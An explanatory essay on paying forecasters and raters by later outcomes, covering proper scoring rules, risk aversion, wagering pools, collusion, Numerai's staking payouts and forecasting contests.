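# Paying forecasters and raters from later outcomes: when it keeps them honest

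## When pay makes an honest forecast the best forecast

Many organisations pay people to judge how likely something is, or how good. A weather company forecasts the chance of rain, an analyst tells an investor whether a project will succeed, an agency grades a bond, and a rater decides which of two answers from an AI system is better. The buyer can seldom check the judgment when it arrives, but can often check it later, when it rains or stays dry, or when the bond pays or defaults. Paying people by that later result keeps the judgment honest under some payment rules, but under others that can look just as sensible, people earn more by exaggerating or hedging.

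Researchers call the general problem *information elicitation*, which *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) describes as designing mechanisms that lead strategic people to report private information truthfully. The *principal* is the person or organisation that requests and pays for the forecast or rating. A *rater* is someone the principal pays to judge the quality of something, such as a bond or an AI system's answer. A *downstream outcome* is an event or result that becomes known after the forecast or rating, and on which the payment can depend. A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's true belief is the best strategy. The best understood payment rules apply to probability forecasts. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a reported probability and the observed outcome into a score or payment.

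### Why the Brier score works

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Let r be the probability they report, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If a principal pays 1 − |r − x|, so that reports closer to the outcome earn more, the forecaster's expected pay is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This increases with r, so the best report is 1.0, not 0.7. Under this rule, everyone who thinks rain is even slightly more likely than not will report that it is certain.

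Squaring the distance cures this. The Brier score is 1 − (r − x)², and a forecaster with belief p expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and reduces expected pay otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 0.79 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by reporting 1.0, a difference of (0.3)² = 0.09. The middle term, p(1 − p), measures the forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the event. Changing the report doesn't affect this term, but learning more about the weather would.

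A scoring rule is *proper* if the true belief gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives less. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. The expected scores for a belief of 0.7, using natural logarithms, are:

| Report | Pay for closeness | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
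|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The two proper rules differ most for forecasts at or near 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports certainty and turns out to be wrong gets zero under the Brier score but owes an unlimited penalty under the logarithmic rule. A principal who uses the logarithmic rule must therefore either forbid reports of 0 and 1 or accept that nobody could pay the penalty.

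Noarov's *Will it Rain Tomorrow* (2020) traces the quadratic rule to Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasting in 1950, and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. The class of proper rules is infinite and has a simple geometry. Savage explored the whole class in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to general probability spaces in 2007.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a short proof. On a graph of expected score against the forecaster's belief, each fixed report is a straight line, because it brings one payment if the event happens and another if it does not. Under a proper rule, an honest report earns the highest expected score available at each belief, so the honest forecaster's score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve (one that bends upwards). Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule if the payment for reporting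 r is the height of the curve's tangent at r, read at belief 1 if the event happens and at belief 0 if it does not. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so misreporting never raises the expected score, and it always lowers the score if the curve has no straight stretches. For the Brier score, the curve is 1 − p + p², where p is the belief. Its tangent at 1.0 has height 0.70 at belief 0.7, which is the figure in the table.

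Economists also describe a scoring rule as a menu, as *Dual Scoring* does. Each item on the menu sets a payment for every possible outcome, and the forecaster picks an item by reporting a probability. This makes it easier to see why Chen and Waggoner can turn any decision problem into a proper rule. The principal works out which decision would be best if the report were correct, and pays the forecaster whatever that decision turns out to be worth. A forecaster who misreports is then choosing a decision that he or she expects to be worth less.

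### Paying for an improvement on the last forecast

A principal who scores ten forecasters separately pays ten times and still has ten numbers to reconcile. A betting market produces one number, but it works badly when few people trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed market scoring rules to avoid both problems. A *market scoring rule* is a prediction market in which each trader receives the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Suppose the market opens at 0.5, one trader moves it to 0.7 and another moves it to 0.9. If the event happens, the Brier scores of the three forecasts are 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99, so the traders earn 0.16 and 0.08. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.75, 0.51 and 0.19, so the traders lose 0.24 and 0.32. The previous forecast is already fixed when a trader arrives, so the amount subtracted does not depend on what the trader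 reports. Each trader therefore faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, and one with a single chance to trade does best by moving the market to his or her true belief. The principal's bill depends only on the opening and closing forecasts, because the scores of the forecasts in between cancel. With the Brier score and an opening at 0.5, the bill cannot exceed 0.25, however many people trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes this as groups costing no more than individuals.

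When traders can trade more than once, an early report also informs everyone else, which can affect when they choose to report. Chen and Waggoner prove that in equilibrium each trader is honest at their last opportunity, and that the timing of earlier reports depends on how one trader's information affects the value of another's. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because each is worth less once the other is public, so their owners hurry to trade. Temperature and dew point are closer to complements, because rain is more likely when the two are close and neither is very informative alone. Someone who knows the temperature therefore gains by waiting until the price reflects the dew point. The closing price is still good in both cases, but a principal who needs a good price by noon may not get one.

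### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty pays took one line of algebra, and it used several assumptions without stating them.

- The forecaster wants the highest expected score and nothing else. Somebody who wants to beat rivals to a single prize wants something different, and so does somebody who dislikes risk.
- The forecaster cannot affect the event. In the algebra p stays put while r varies, which fails if the person predicting a delay can also cause one.
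- The forecaster has no interest in what the principal does with the report. An adviser who hopes to see a project go ahead has a reason to overstate its chances, whatever the score.
- The principal observes the outcome correctly and scores the report against it.

Errors in recording outcomes change the forecaster's best report. Suppose the principal records the wrong outcome one time in ten, at random. A forecaster who knows this and is 95% sure of the event should report 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, the chance that the record will show the event. The scoring rule still elicits an honest probability, but of the recorded outcome rather than the actual one. When the errors are random and their rate is known, the principal can calculate the forecaster's original belief from the report. If the errors favour one kind of answer and the forecaster knows which, the reports will be biased towards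 it too.

### Side payments and dislike of risk

Forecasters often gain or lose from the event itself. One may own shares that fall when inflation rises, or hold a ticket that pays out if it rains. This does no harm as long as the forecaster cares only about expected money. If the ticket is worth k when it rains, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects an extra 0.7k whatever he or she reports. Every entry in a column of the table rises by the same amount, so the best report does not change. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, state the general result that a proper rule remains proper if the principal adds one constant to the payment when the event occurs and a different constant when it does not.

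But most people are risk averse and would give up some expected money for a steadier income. That alone is enough to break the guarantee, even with no ticket. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 0.75 chance of success and whose pay is 100 times the Brier score. An honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, which averages 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who is risk averse enough will prefer the certain 75 to the higher average pay from reporting honestly.

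The best report for such an analyst in fact lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that with two outcomes and a rule that treats them symmetrically, risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards one half, and that they shade more the more risk averse they are. For the logarithmic rule they find an exact formula. It assumes exponential utility, a standard model in which one number, α, measures dislike of risk and does not change with wealth. If b is the size of the payment, then

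odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1 + αb)).

When αb = 1, the forecaster reports the square root of the odds they believe, so a belief of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes a report of about 0.60.

If this forecaster holds the ticket that pays k if it rains, the same calculation multiplies the odds of the belief by e^(−αk) before taking the root. With αk = 1, the report drops to about 0.48. The forecaster thinks rain is more likely than not but reports that it is less likely, as a form of insurance, because a low report pays best on a dry day, when the ticket is worthless. A principal who did not know about the ticket could not tell this report from a real belief of 0.48.

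*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares several ways of eliciting a probability. It introduces the "no-stakes condition", which holds when the forecaster has no other stake in the event. If the forecaster's utility is linear in money, all the procedures recover the true belief. With a scoring rule and nonlinear utility, the no-stakes condition is not enough to guarantee honesty, although reports approach the true belief as the payments shrink towards zero.

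Paying very little, as that last result suggests, does not always reduce shading. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that for one common family of preferences (constant relative risk aversion), scaling the payment up or down doesn't change the shading. The two results are compatible because a small gamble can feel as risky, in proportion, as a large one if the forecaster's utility depends on the scoring payment alone, whereas a small enough gamble hardly matters if it depends on total wealth.

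Armantier and Treich tested in an experiment whether this matters in practice. Subjects were paid under a quadratic rule to report probabilities for rolls of two ten-sided dice, so the true probabilities were known. Higher payments produced larger biases, while reports made without payment were less biased but noisier. Subjects who would receive a bonus if the event occurred reported significantly lower probabilities for it, as the theory predicts. Those who could bet on the event distorted their reports more when they had bet more. The effects were mostly in the predicted direction, though their sizes did not always match the theory. Armantier and Treich also point out that traders under a market scoring rule always have a stake, because what they owe for the previous forecast depends on the outcome. Giving each trader a proper rule therefore protects the principal only if the traders are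 risk-neutral.

If the principal knows the forecaster's utility function, it can adjust the payments to cancel the curvature, making the rule proper in utility rather than in money. Principals rarely know that much, but they can also pay with a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a Brier score of 0.79 gives a 79% chance. Because there are only two possible results, anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. The ticket still distorts the forecast, though, because a risk-averse person values the prize more when the ticket fails.

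A principal cannot draw an exact probability from everybody with one schedule of ordinary cash payments. Liu and Saona characterise the rules that stay proper at every degree of risk aversion in their model. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds. Either the report makes no difference to the payment, or the forecaster receives a fixed higher amount when the outcome they called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount when it does not. Under the second kind, the principal learns only whether the forecaster believes the probability is above or below one half.

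### Honest reports and costly research

A forecaster who has done no work and reports 0.5 because they have no idea is being honest. Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but some offer very little extra reward for forming a better-informed belief.

In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst can buy research before forecasting, and the reward for doing so depends heavily on the scoring rule. The analyst starts with a belief of 0.5, and the research moves it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. Under the Brier score, research raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, a gain of 0.0625. Another rule pays 1 if the analyst puts the outcome on the correct side of one half, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, research raises the chance of being paid from one half to three quarters, a gain of 0.25. Both rules are proper and keep payments between 0 and 1, but the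 second rewards the same research four times as much. If the research costs 0.1, a risk-neutral analyst buys it under the all-or-nothing rule but not under the Brier score.

The all-or-nothing rule is proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the same, so the analyst loses nothing by reporting honestly, but also has no incentive to get the exact probability right. Liu and Saona find that risk aversion can raise or lower what an analyst would pay for the research. A moderately risk-averse analyst would pay slightly more than a risk-neutral one, about 0.263 against 0.25, but the amount falls towards zero for extremely risk-averse analysts.

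Principals who want an exact probability need a way to rank the strictly proper rules, and *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) gives one. In its model, the forecaster predicts tomorrow's flip of a biased coin, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Today the forecaster may flip the same coin as many times as they like, at a cost of c per flip. The flips represent any research done in small, repeatable steps, such as asking one more person which of two advertisements they would click.

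Let R(p) be the expected payment to an honest forecaster with belief p, which is the convex curve from before, and let R″(p) measure how sharply it bends. After n flips, one more flip moves the estimate by roughly 1/n, and the bend in the curve turns that movement into an expected gain of about p(1 − p)R″(p)/2n². The forecaster stops when this gain falls to c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/2c) flips. Where the curve is flatter the forecaster stops sooner and the estimate is rougher. Averaging the resulting error over all possible coins gives the *incentivization index*:

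Ind = ∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/R″(x)]^(1/4) dx.

As the cost per flip, c, approaches zero, the average error approaches about 0.95 × c^(1/4) × Ind, so a rule with a lower Ind leads to smaller errors. Rules can be compared fairly only on the same scale, because doubling every payment would reduce the average error under any rule. Neyman and colleagues therefore rescale each rule so that a forecaster who never flips expects to earn 0 and one who knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average.

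On that scale, the index is about 0.279 for the Brier score, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, and 0.253 for the best possible rule, which Neyman and colleagues also derive. The logarithmic rule does better than the Brier score because it keeps people working on questions where one answer is much more likely than the other. At a cost of 0.0001 per flip, a forecaster under the logarithmic rule flips about 160 times whatever the coin's bias. Under the Brier score, the forecaster flips a fair coin about 170 times but a coin that lands heads one time in twenty only about 75 times.

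To close the 7% gap in error with the logarithmic rule, a principal using the Brier score would have to raise all its payments by about a third, because error falls only with the fourth root of the cost of a flip relative to the payment. Some will think that worth paying, because the Brier score limits how much a forecaster can lose, unlike the logarithmic rule.

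## Forecasters who stake money in a common pool

A principal can divide a fixed sum among forecasters according to their accuracy instead of paying each one separately, or can contribute nothing and have the less accurate forecasters pay the more accurate ones. Either way, each forecaster's pay must depend on how the others did, and some payment rules that do this remove the incentive to be honest.

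### Dividing a fixed sum

The simplest method gives each forecaster a share equal to their own score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong with two forecasters. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and the second reports a probability of 1. The table shows the first forecaster's share of the money under this method and under one that subtracts scores instead of dividing them.

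| Method | Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the sum | 0.5 | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Dividing by the sum | 0.8 | 0.490 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| Subtracting | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Subtracting | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.680 | 0.580 |

If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and the first forecaster takes the whole pool, even with a poor score. Raising the report therefore loses the first forecaster nothing in that case and increases their share if the event happens. The problem remains with a less extreme rival. Against one who reports 0.9, the best report for someone who believes 0.5 is about 0.56. The sum of the scores differs between the two outcomes, so an extra point of score earns a larger share of the pool in one outcome than in the other.

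*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the subtracting method, which pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose three people report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.64, and their payments are +0.215, +0.095 and −0.31. The payments add up to zero whatever the reports and the outcome, so the principal pays nothing. Honest reporting is still each forecaster's best strategy because, as under Hanson's market scoring rule, forecasters cannot change the amount subtracted from their own score.

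A principal who does want to hand out a fixed sum can start each of n forecasters with an equal share and then adjust it:

share = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The shares add up to one and are never negative if scores lie between 0 and 1. The formula keeps forecasters honest, but it gives them little reason to do any work in a large group, because no share can exceed 2/n. With $1,000 and 100 forecasters, a forecaster who scores 1 while everyone else scores 0 gets $20, and the others get close to $10 each. The research in Liu and Saona's example, which raised an analyst's expected Brier score by 0.0625, would add about 63 cents to the analyst's expected payment here.

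### Letting forecasters choose their stakes

Kilgour and Gerchak's rule also exposes everyone to the same possible loss, which suits neither cautious forecasters nor confident ones. Someone who expects to outscore nine rivals has an incentive to enter twice under different names with the same forecast. Each entry is then compared with the nine rivals and the duplicate, so it earns nine-tenths of what a single entry would have earned, and the two together earn 1.8 times as much.

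Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, solve both problems by letting people choose how much to risk. They start from a racetrack pool, where the people who backed the winner divide all the money in proportion to their bets. The best bet depends on how everyone else bets. If $900 is on an event and $100 is against it, a small winning bet on the event pays about $1.11 per dollar and one against it pays about $10. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely should therefore bet against it.

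Lambert and colleagues change the racetrack rule in two steps. They first scale down the winnings and losses so that the amount bet on each side no longer affects which side is the better bet. People then back whichever outcome they think more likely, but someone who is 60% sure makes the same bet as someone who is 90% sure. The second step replaces "right or wrong" with a Brier score. The result is

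net payment = stake × (own score − average score of all players, weighted by stake).

With three players, the payments might be:

| Stake | Report | Net payment if the event happens | Net payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.9 | +$1.89 | −$4.71 |
| $30 | 0.6 | +$1.17 | −$0.63 |
| $60 | 0.5 | −$3.06 | +$5.34 |

Each column adds up to zero, and nobody can lose more than their stake. The average is weighted by stake, so splitting a stake between several names changes nothing. Lambert and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only smooth rule that treats players alike, pays more in expectation the closer a report is to the truth and less the closer the others' reports are, gives no advantage to false names, and depends only on the relative sizes of the stakes. The only possible variation is to scale all the transfers down by a constant. If closeness to the truth can be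 measured by something other than the distance between probabilities, any proper score between 0 and 1 can replace the Brier score. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the same rule to combine the predictions of language models.

Winnings in a common pool come from the other players, so a player who knows that the others are better informed expects to lose and should stay away, unless they enjoy betting for its own sake. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a principal who wants expert forecasts can add a lump sum to the pool, or join as a player with a forecast and a stake of its own. If the principal joins, forecasters profit from its stake only if they are more accurate than it is, which discourages those who know less.

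Whether the pool still keeps forecasters honest depends on how the subsidy is added. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) adds a client's payment to a pool like this one. Each forecaster's share of that payment is their stake times their score, divided by the total of stake times score across all forecasters. This is the division that failed in the first table, so the paper's theorem establishes only that the combined payment is "conditionally truthful".

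### When forecasters learn from each other

Lambert and colleagues' guarantee of honesty applies to forecasters with *immutable beliefs*, who would not change their minds on seeing what the others reported. This assumption fits two people who have agreed to disagree and bet on it, but it fits experts less well, since they usually think their colleagues know something they don't.

An artificial example shows why this matters. Suppose a forecaster is paid a Brier score multiplied by a colleague's report. If the colleague's report is a fixed number, the multiplication doesn't change the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. But if the colleague is well informed, the report will tend to be high when the event is going to happen. The forecaster's score then counts for more when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the forecaster can expect to earn more by overstating the event's probability.

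Witkowski and colleagues work through an example with four forecasters, using a variant of the wagering rule that Lambert and colleagues suggested earlier. The variant compares forecasters in pairs and multiplies the difference in their Brier scores by a factor that increases with the reports of the other two. At the start, everyone thinks the event has a probability of 0.5. Each forecaster then sees a private signal, which is right 80% of the time for the first forecaster and 70% for the other three. Those three report honestly, so each reports either 0.7 or 0.3.

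Suppose the first forecaster's signal points to the event, giving a belief of 0.8. If the event is going to happen, the others have probably seen favourable signals too, and the multiplier averages 0.6. If it isn't, the multiplier averages about 0.448. The best report weights each outcome by its multiplier:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) ≈ 0.843.

The forecaster gains by reporting 0.843 instead of 0.8, despite being the best informed of the four. They don't need to calculate that exact figure to profit, because any report slightly above 0.8 earns more than an honest one.

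Kilgour and Gerchak's rule doesn't have this weakness, because it subtracts the others' scores and never multiplies by anything that depends on them. Witkowski and colleagues prove that under such a rule honesty remains best whatever a forecaster thinks the others know. Lambert and colleagues' own rule falls in between. A player's own score counts towards the average they have to beat, and it counts for more when their stake is a larger share of the pool. How much their report affects their payoff therefore depends on the total staked. If the total tends to be larger before one outcome, players will skew their reports towards that outcome.

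Lambert and colleagues calculate this bias for a pool of three players, with stakes limited to between $1 and $10. One player knows nothing and bets for fun, another always knows the outcome, and the third learns it only in some of the cases where the event will not happen, and bets only then. A large pool therefore suggests that the event will not happen, and the uninformed player, whose belief is 0.5, does best by reporting about 0.494. The bias shrinks as the pool grows. By their formula, someone whose stake is always 1% of the pool will misstate their belief by about one percentage point at most. More serious failures occur in variants where other people's reports change the size of the prize.

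### Agreeing on a common report

When a principal pays several forecasters separately under a proper scoring rule, they can earn more by agreeing on what to report. For example, two forecasters with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, each paid by Brier score, could both report the average, 0.6.

| | Total paid for honest reports | Total paid if both report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
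| Event does not happen | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The two forecasters together gain 0.08 whether or not the event happens. The gain is always half the squared difference between their beliefs, so it disappears only if they already agree. They need a side agreement because one of them can still lose individually. If the event happens, the forecaster who believed 0.8 gets 0.84 instead of the 0.96 an honest report would have earned. Under the agreement, once the outcome is known, each takes what an honest report would have earned and they split the extra 0.08.

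Chun and Shachter's *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) proves that every strictly proper rule has this problem and gives a formula for the common report. For the Brier score, the common report is the average of the forecasters' beliefs. For the logarithmic rule, it is the probability (here about 0.62) whose log odds are the average of the forecasters' log odds.

Colluding forecasters can profit from any common report within a range. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of three experts who believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. Any common report between 54.6% and 63.7% guarantees them a profit. The principal pays more for less information, because three identical reports hide the experts' disagreement and make it impossible to learn which of them to trust next time.

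A pool whose payoffs sum to zero limits the damage from collusion, because if everyone colludes there is nobody left to take money from. A smaller group can still profit at the expense of the rest. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, the two forecasters above would together gain 0.04 from a third who was not part of the agreement.

Chun and Shachter called this kind of collusion *arbitrage* and asked whether any rule that rewards honest reporting could prevent it. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) shows that some can. Scoring each forecaster separately never prevents it, so each person's payment under such a rule must also depend on the others' reports. The rules in that paper prevent any group from guaranteeing itself a higher total payment, but a group can still agree on reports that every member expects to earn more from. *Strictly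 Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) constructs strictly proper rules that prevent this too.

### Numerai's staked predictions

The hedge fund Numerai has run a large staking scheme for years. It gives outside modellers encrypted stock-market data, and they predict which stocks will do better than others. They can stake NMR, a cryptocurrency Numerai created, on their predictions. Numerai averages the predictions, weighted by stake, into a *Meta Model* that it uses to trade. It also scores predictions with no stake, but gives them no weight in the model.

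Numerai's *Staking* sets out the payout rule for its main tournament, called Classic. For rounds from November 6, 2026,

payout = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC),

with the scores measured over 60 trading days. A modeller can earn at most 200% of the round's stake and lose at most 100%. If the two scores were 0.02 and 0.01, a stake of 10 NMR would earn 4.8 NMR. When the total is negative, Numerai destroys, or "burns", part of the stake. Losers' tokens therefore do not go to the winners, as they would in Lambert and colleagues' pool, and Numerai funds the payouts itself.

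NCORR measures accuracy, as the correlation between a modeller's predictions and a target based on later stock returns. NMMC measures contribution to the Meta Model. Before calculating either one, as Numerai's *Scoring* explains, it strips out whatever a set of known signals already accounts for. To measure contribution it also removes the part of the predictions that moves in line with the Meta Model, and checks how well the remainder tracks the target. Numerai's *Definitions* gives the formulas. In a simplified version, contribution equals the model's correlation with the target, minus the Meta Model's correlation with the target multiplied by the correlation between the two models. If the Meta Model's own correlation with the target is 0.025, three invented models would fare as follows:

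| Model | Correlation with target | Correlation with Meta Model | Contribution | Payout as share of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.8 | 0.010 | +56% |
| B | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.010 | +44% |
| C | 0.015 | 0.8 | −0.005 | −4% |

Model B is half as accurate as model A but adds just as much. Model C is as accurate as model B, but its owner loses money because it is mostly a worse copy of what the fund already has.

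Modellers could once avoid this test. They could choose to be paid for accuracy alone or for some mix of accuracy and contribution, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on Staking and Payouts*. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, Numerai explained why it was ending the choice. Many people with large stakes had chosen accuracy alone, and their models had persistently made the Meta Model worse. They lost hardly any tokens for it, so they kept their large weights. A participant who replied to that post calculated that the 20 largest stakes made up 50.6% of the Meta Model, including 38.8% from 12 accounts with below-average results.

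Numerai continued to pay for accuracy, despite the announcement's title. A modeller in *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* summarised the next formula as 0.5 times accuracy plus 3 times contribution. In January 2026 Numerai raised the multipliers from 0.5 and 2 to 0.75 and 2.25, and in August it raised them again, to 3 and 15. The August increase was smaller than it looks because Numerai also stopped using the same stake to back many overlapping rounds at once. Since November, both scores have stripped out known signals. Numerai's *Scoring* page for Signals, a separate tournament that moved to the same type of score, explains that the aim is to find original signals the fund does not already have, rather than to predict returns as such.

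Numerai's accuracy score compares well with the theory. Numerai converts each submission to ranks before scoring it, so the order of the stocks is the main thing modellers can change. Modellers get the highest expected correlation by ranking the stocks according to how they expect them to perform, so an honest ranking is their best choice.

Contribution, by contrast, rewards a modeller for predicting what the Meta Model gets wrong, so someone who expects a stock to do well, but less well than the Meta Model implies, should mark it down. If both scores are treated as simple covariances, modellers do best under the present formula by subtracting four-fifths of the Meta Model's forecast from their own. Hanson's market scoring rule also pays traders for improving on an existing forecast, but they do so by replacing it with their own belief. Numerai averages each new submission with the rest,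 so the most useful submission is a correction rather than a belief. This suits a fund that wants a better average, but a single submission no longer reliably shows what its author thinks will happen.

The limits on payouts also depart from a proper rule. Imagine a model whose uncapped return is equally likely to be +150% or −150%. It has no skill on average, but with losses limited to 100%, its owner expects to gain 25% of the stake. The earlier symmetric limits did not reward this kind of gamble. How much this matters depends on how often returns reach the limit. Numerai says they almost never reached the 5% limit under the older Classic system, but the multipliers are now much higher. Numerai also scheduled a further deduction, starting on November 14, 2026, for modellers whose predictions change a lot between rounds. It reduces gains but not losses. A modeller whose predictions change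 by 0.2 on Numerai's scale keeps about 54% of a positive payout.

Forecasters can also collude, because the payouts do not have to add up to zero. If two models each have a correlation of 0.020 with the target and 0.5 with each other, their average has a correlation of about 0.023 with the target. If both owners submitted the average, each would get about 15% more for accuracy. Numerai calculates each submission's highest correlation with any other in the same round, so identical entries would be easy to spot.

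The closest thing to documented gaming is the episode in which large stakers chose to be paid for accuracy alone. They did not misreport anything, but they picked the payment rule that ignored the harm they were doing. A principal should expect this whenever it offers a choice of payment rules. The episode also shows a drawback of using stakes as weights. Numerai gives a rich modeller with a weak model a lot of influence until losses shrink the stake, whereas Lambert and colleagues' pool lets the principal combine the forecasts however it likes.

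There is less evidence on whether staking produces better predictions. The fund returned 25.45% after fees in 2024, and its assets grew from about $60 million to $550 million over three years, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Those results reflect the data, trading and market as well as the payments. A better test would compare the stake-weighted Meta Model with one that weights the same submissions equally or by past accuracy.

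## Forecasting contests with a single prize

In a contest, unlike a pool, forecasters who come close to winning get nothing. In 2017 Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, asked for predictions of March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. Entrants submitted models that gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and the top five won prizes. In an interview with Kaggle that Witkowski and colleagues quote, the winner, Andrew Landgraf, described building one model of the games and another of rivals' likely submissions, then searching for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". This was a sensible way to win, but it gave Kaggle forecasts chosen to beat other entrants and took effort that could have gone into predicting basketball.

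Organisers have good reasons to run contests anyway. One large prize is simpler to pay out than many small payments and attracts more attention, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for better predictions of its users' film ratings. The prize can also be status. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for them to travel to a conference.

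### Why the best forecast can lose

The standard contest adds up each entrant's Brier scores and gives the prize to the highest total. Suppose two forecasters predict one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and knows that the second will report 0.9. If the first reports 0.8, the second will be closer if the event happens, so the first has only a 0.2 chance of winning. If the first instead reports anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, and their chance of winning rises to 0.8. Exaggerating lowers their expected Brier score, but the contest pays only for finishing first.

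Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example in which the best forecaster cannot win. An event has a true probability of 0.5, and three people report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. One of the two extreme reports is always closer to the outcome, so the person who correctly reports 0.5 always loses. If that person reported 0.95 instead, they would win whenever the event happens, which is half the time.

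In these examples, only one forecaster behaves strategically. Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) studies two forecasters who both behave strategically. Each receives a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary, forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

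Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, work out an equilibrium for a simple case. An expert knows whether the probability of an event is 0.8 or 0.2, while a rival knows only that the two are equally likely. The expert reports that the more likely outcome is certain, and the rival reports 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the principal receives two forecasts of complete certainty. The expert wins 65% of the time.

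Contests to predict a number have a similar problem, though forecasters don't always go to extremes. Witkowski and colleagues consider three people who all know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them reports 0.49 instead, that person is closest whenever the result is below 0.495, and so wins almost half the time.

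### Do more questions help?

Monroe and colleagues show that even the best forecaster may not win in the long run by forecasting honestly. This contradicts the common reply that honest forecasting eventually wins because luck averages out over many questions.

Suppose an expert knows whether each event in a contest has a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. The rivals know nothing and report 0.5 every time, which earns them a Brier score of 0.75 per question. An honest expert beats them only if the likelier outcome occurs on more than 65% of the questions. An expert who hedges by reporting 0.65 and 0.35 beats them if it occurs on more than 57.5%. Hedging lowers the expert's expected score but makes the expert less likely to lose to the rivals through bad luck.

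| Number of questions | Honest expert's chance of winning | Hedging expert's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| 30 | 97.4% | 99.7% |

Monroe and colleagues prove that if the expert's advantage is large enough, no equilibrium is even approximately honest, however many questions the organiser adds. The table suggests this may matter less in practice, because once there are 30 questions, hedging adds little more than two percentage points to the expert's chance of winning. An expert with even a mild preference for honesty might not bother to hedge.

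The common reply works better when two forecasters are about equally good and unsure what the other will report. Each forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost in proportion to their score, so the report that maximises their expected score also nearly maximises their chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues find that the amount by which a report can differ from the forecaster's belief shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 16 times as many questions. But adding questions also makes it clearer which forecaster is better, and the result no longer applies once one is clearly ahead. If several good forecasters compete, each must beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or far behind.

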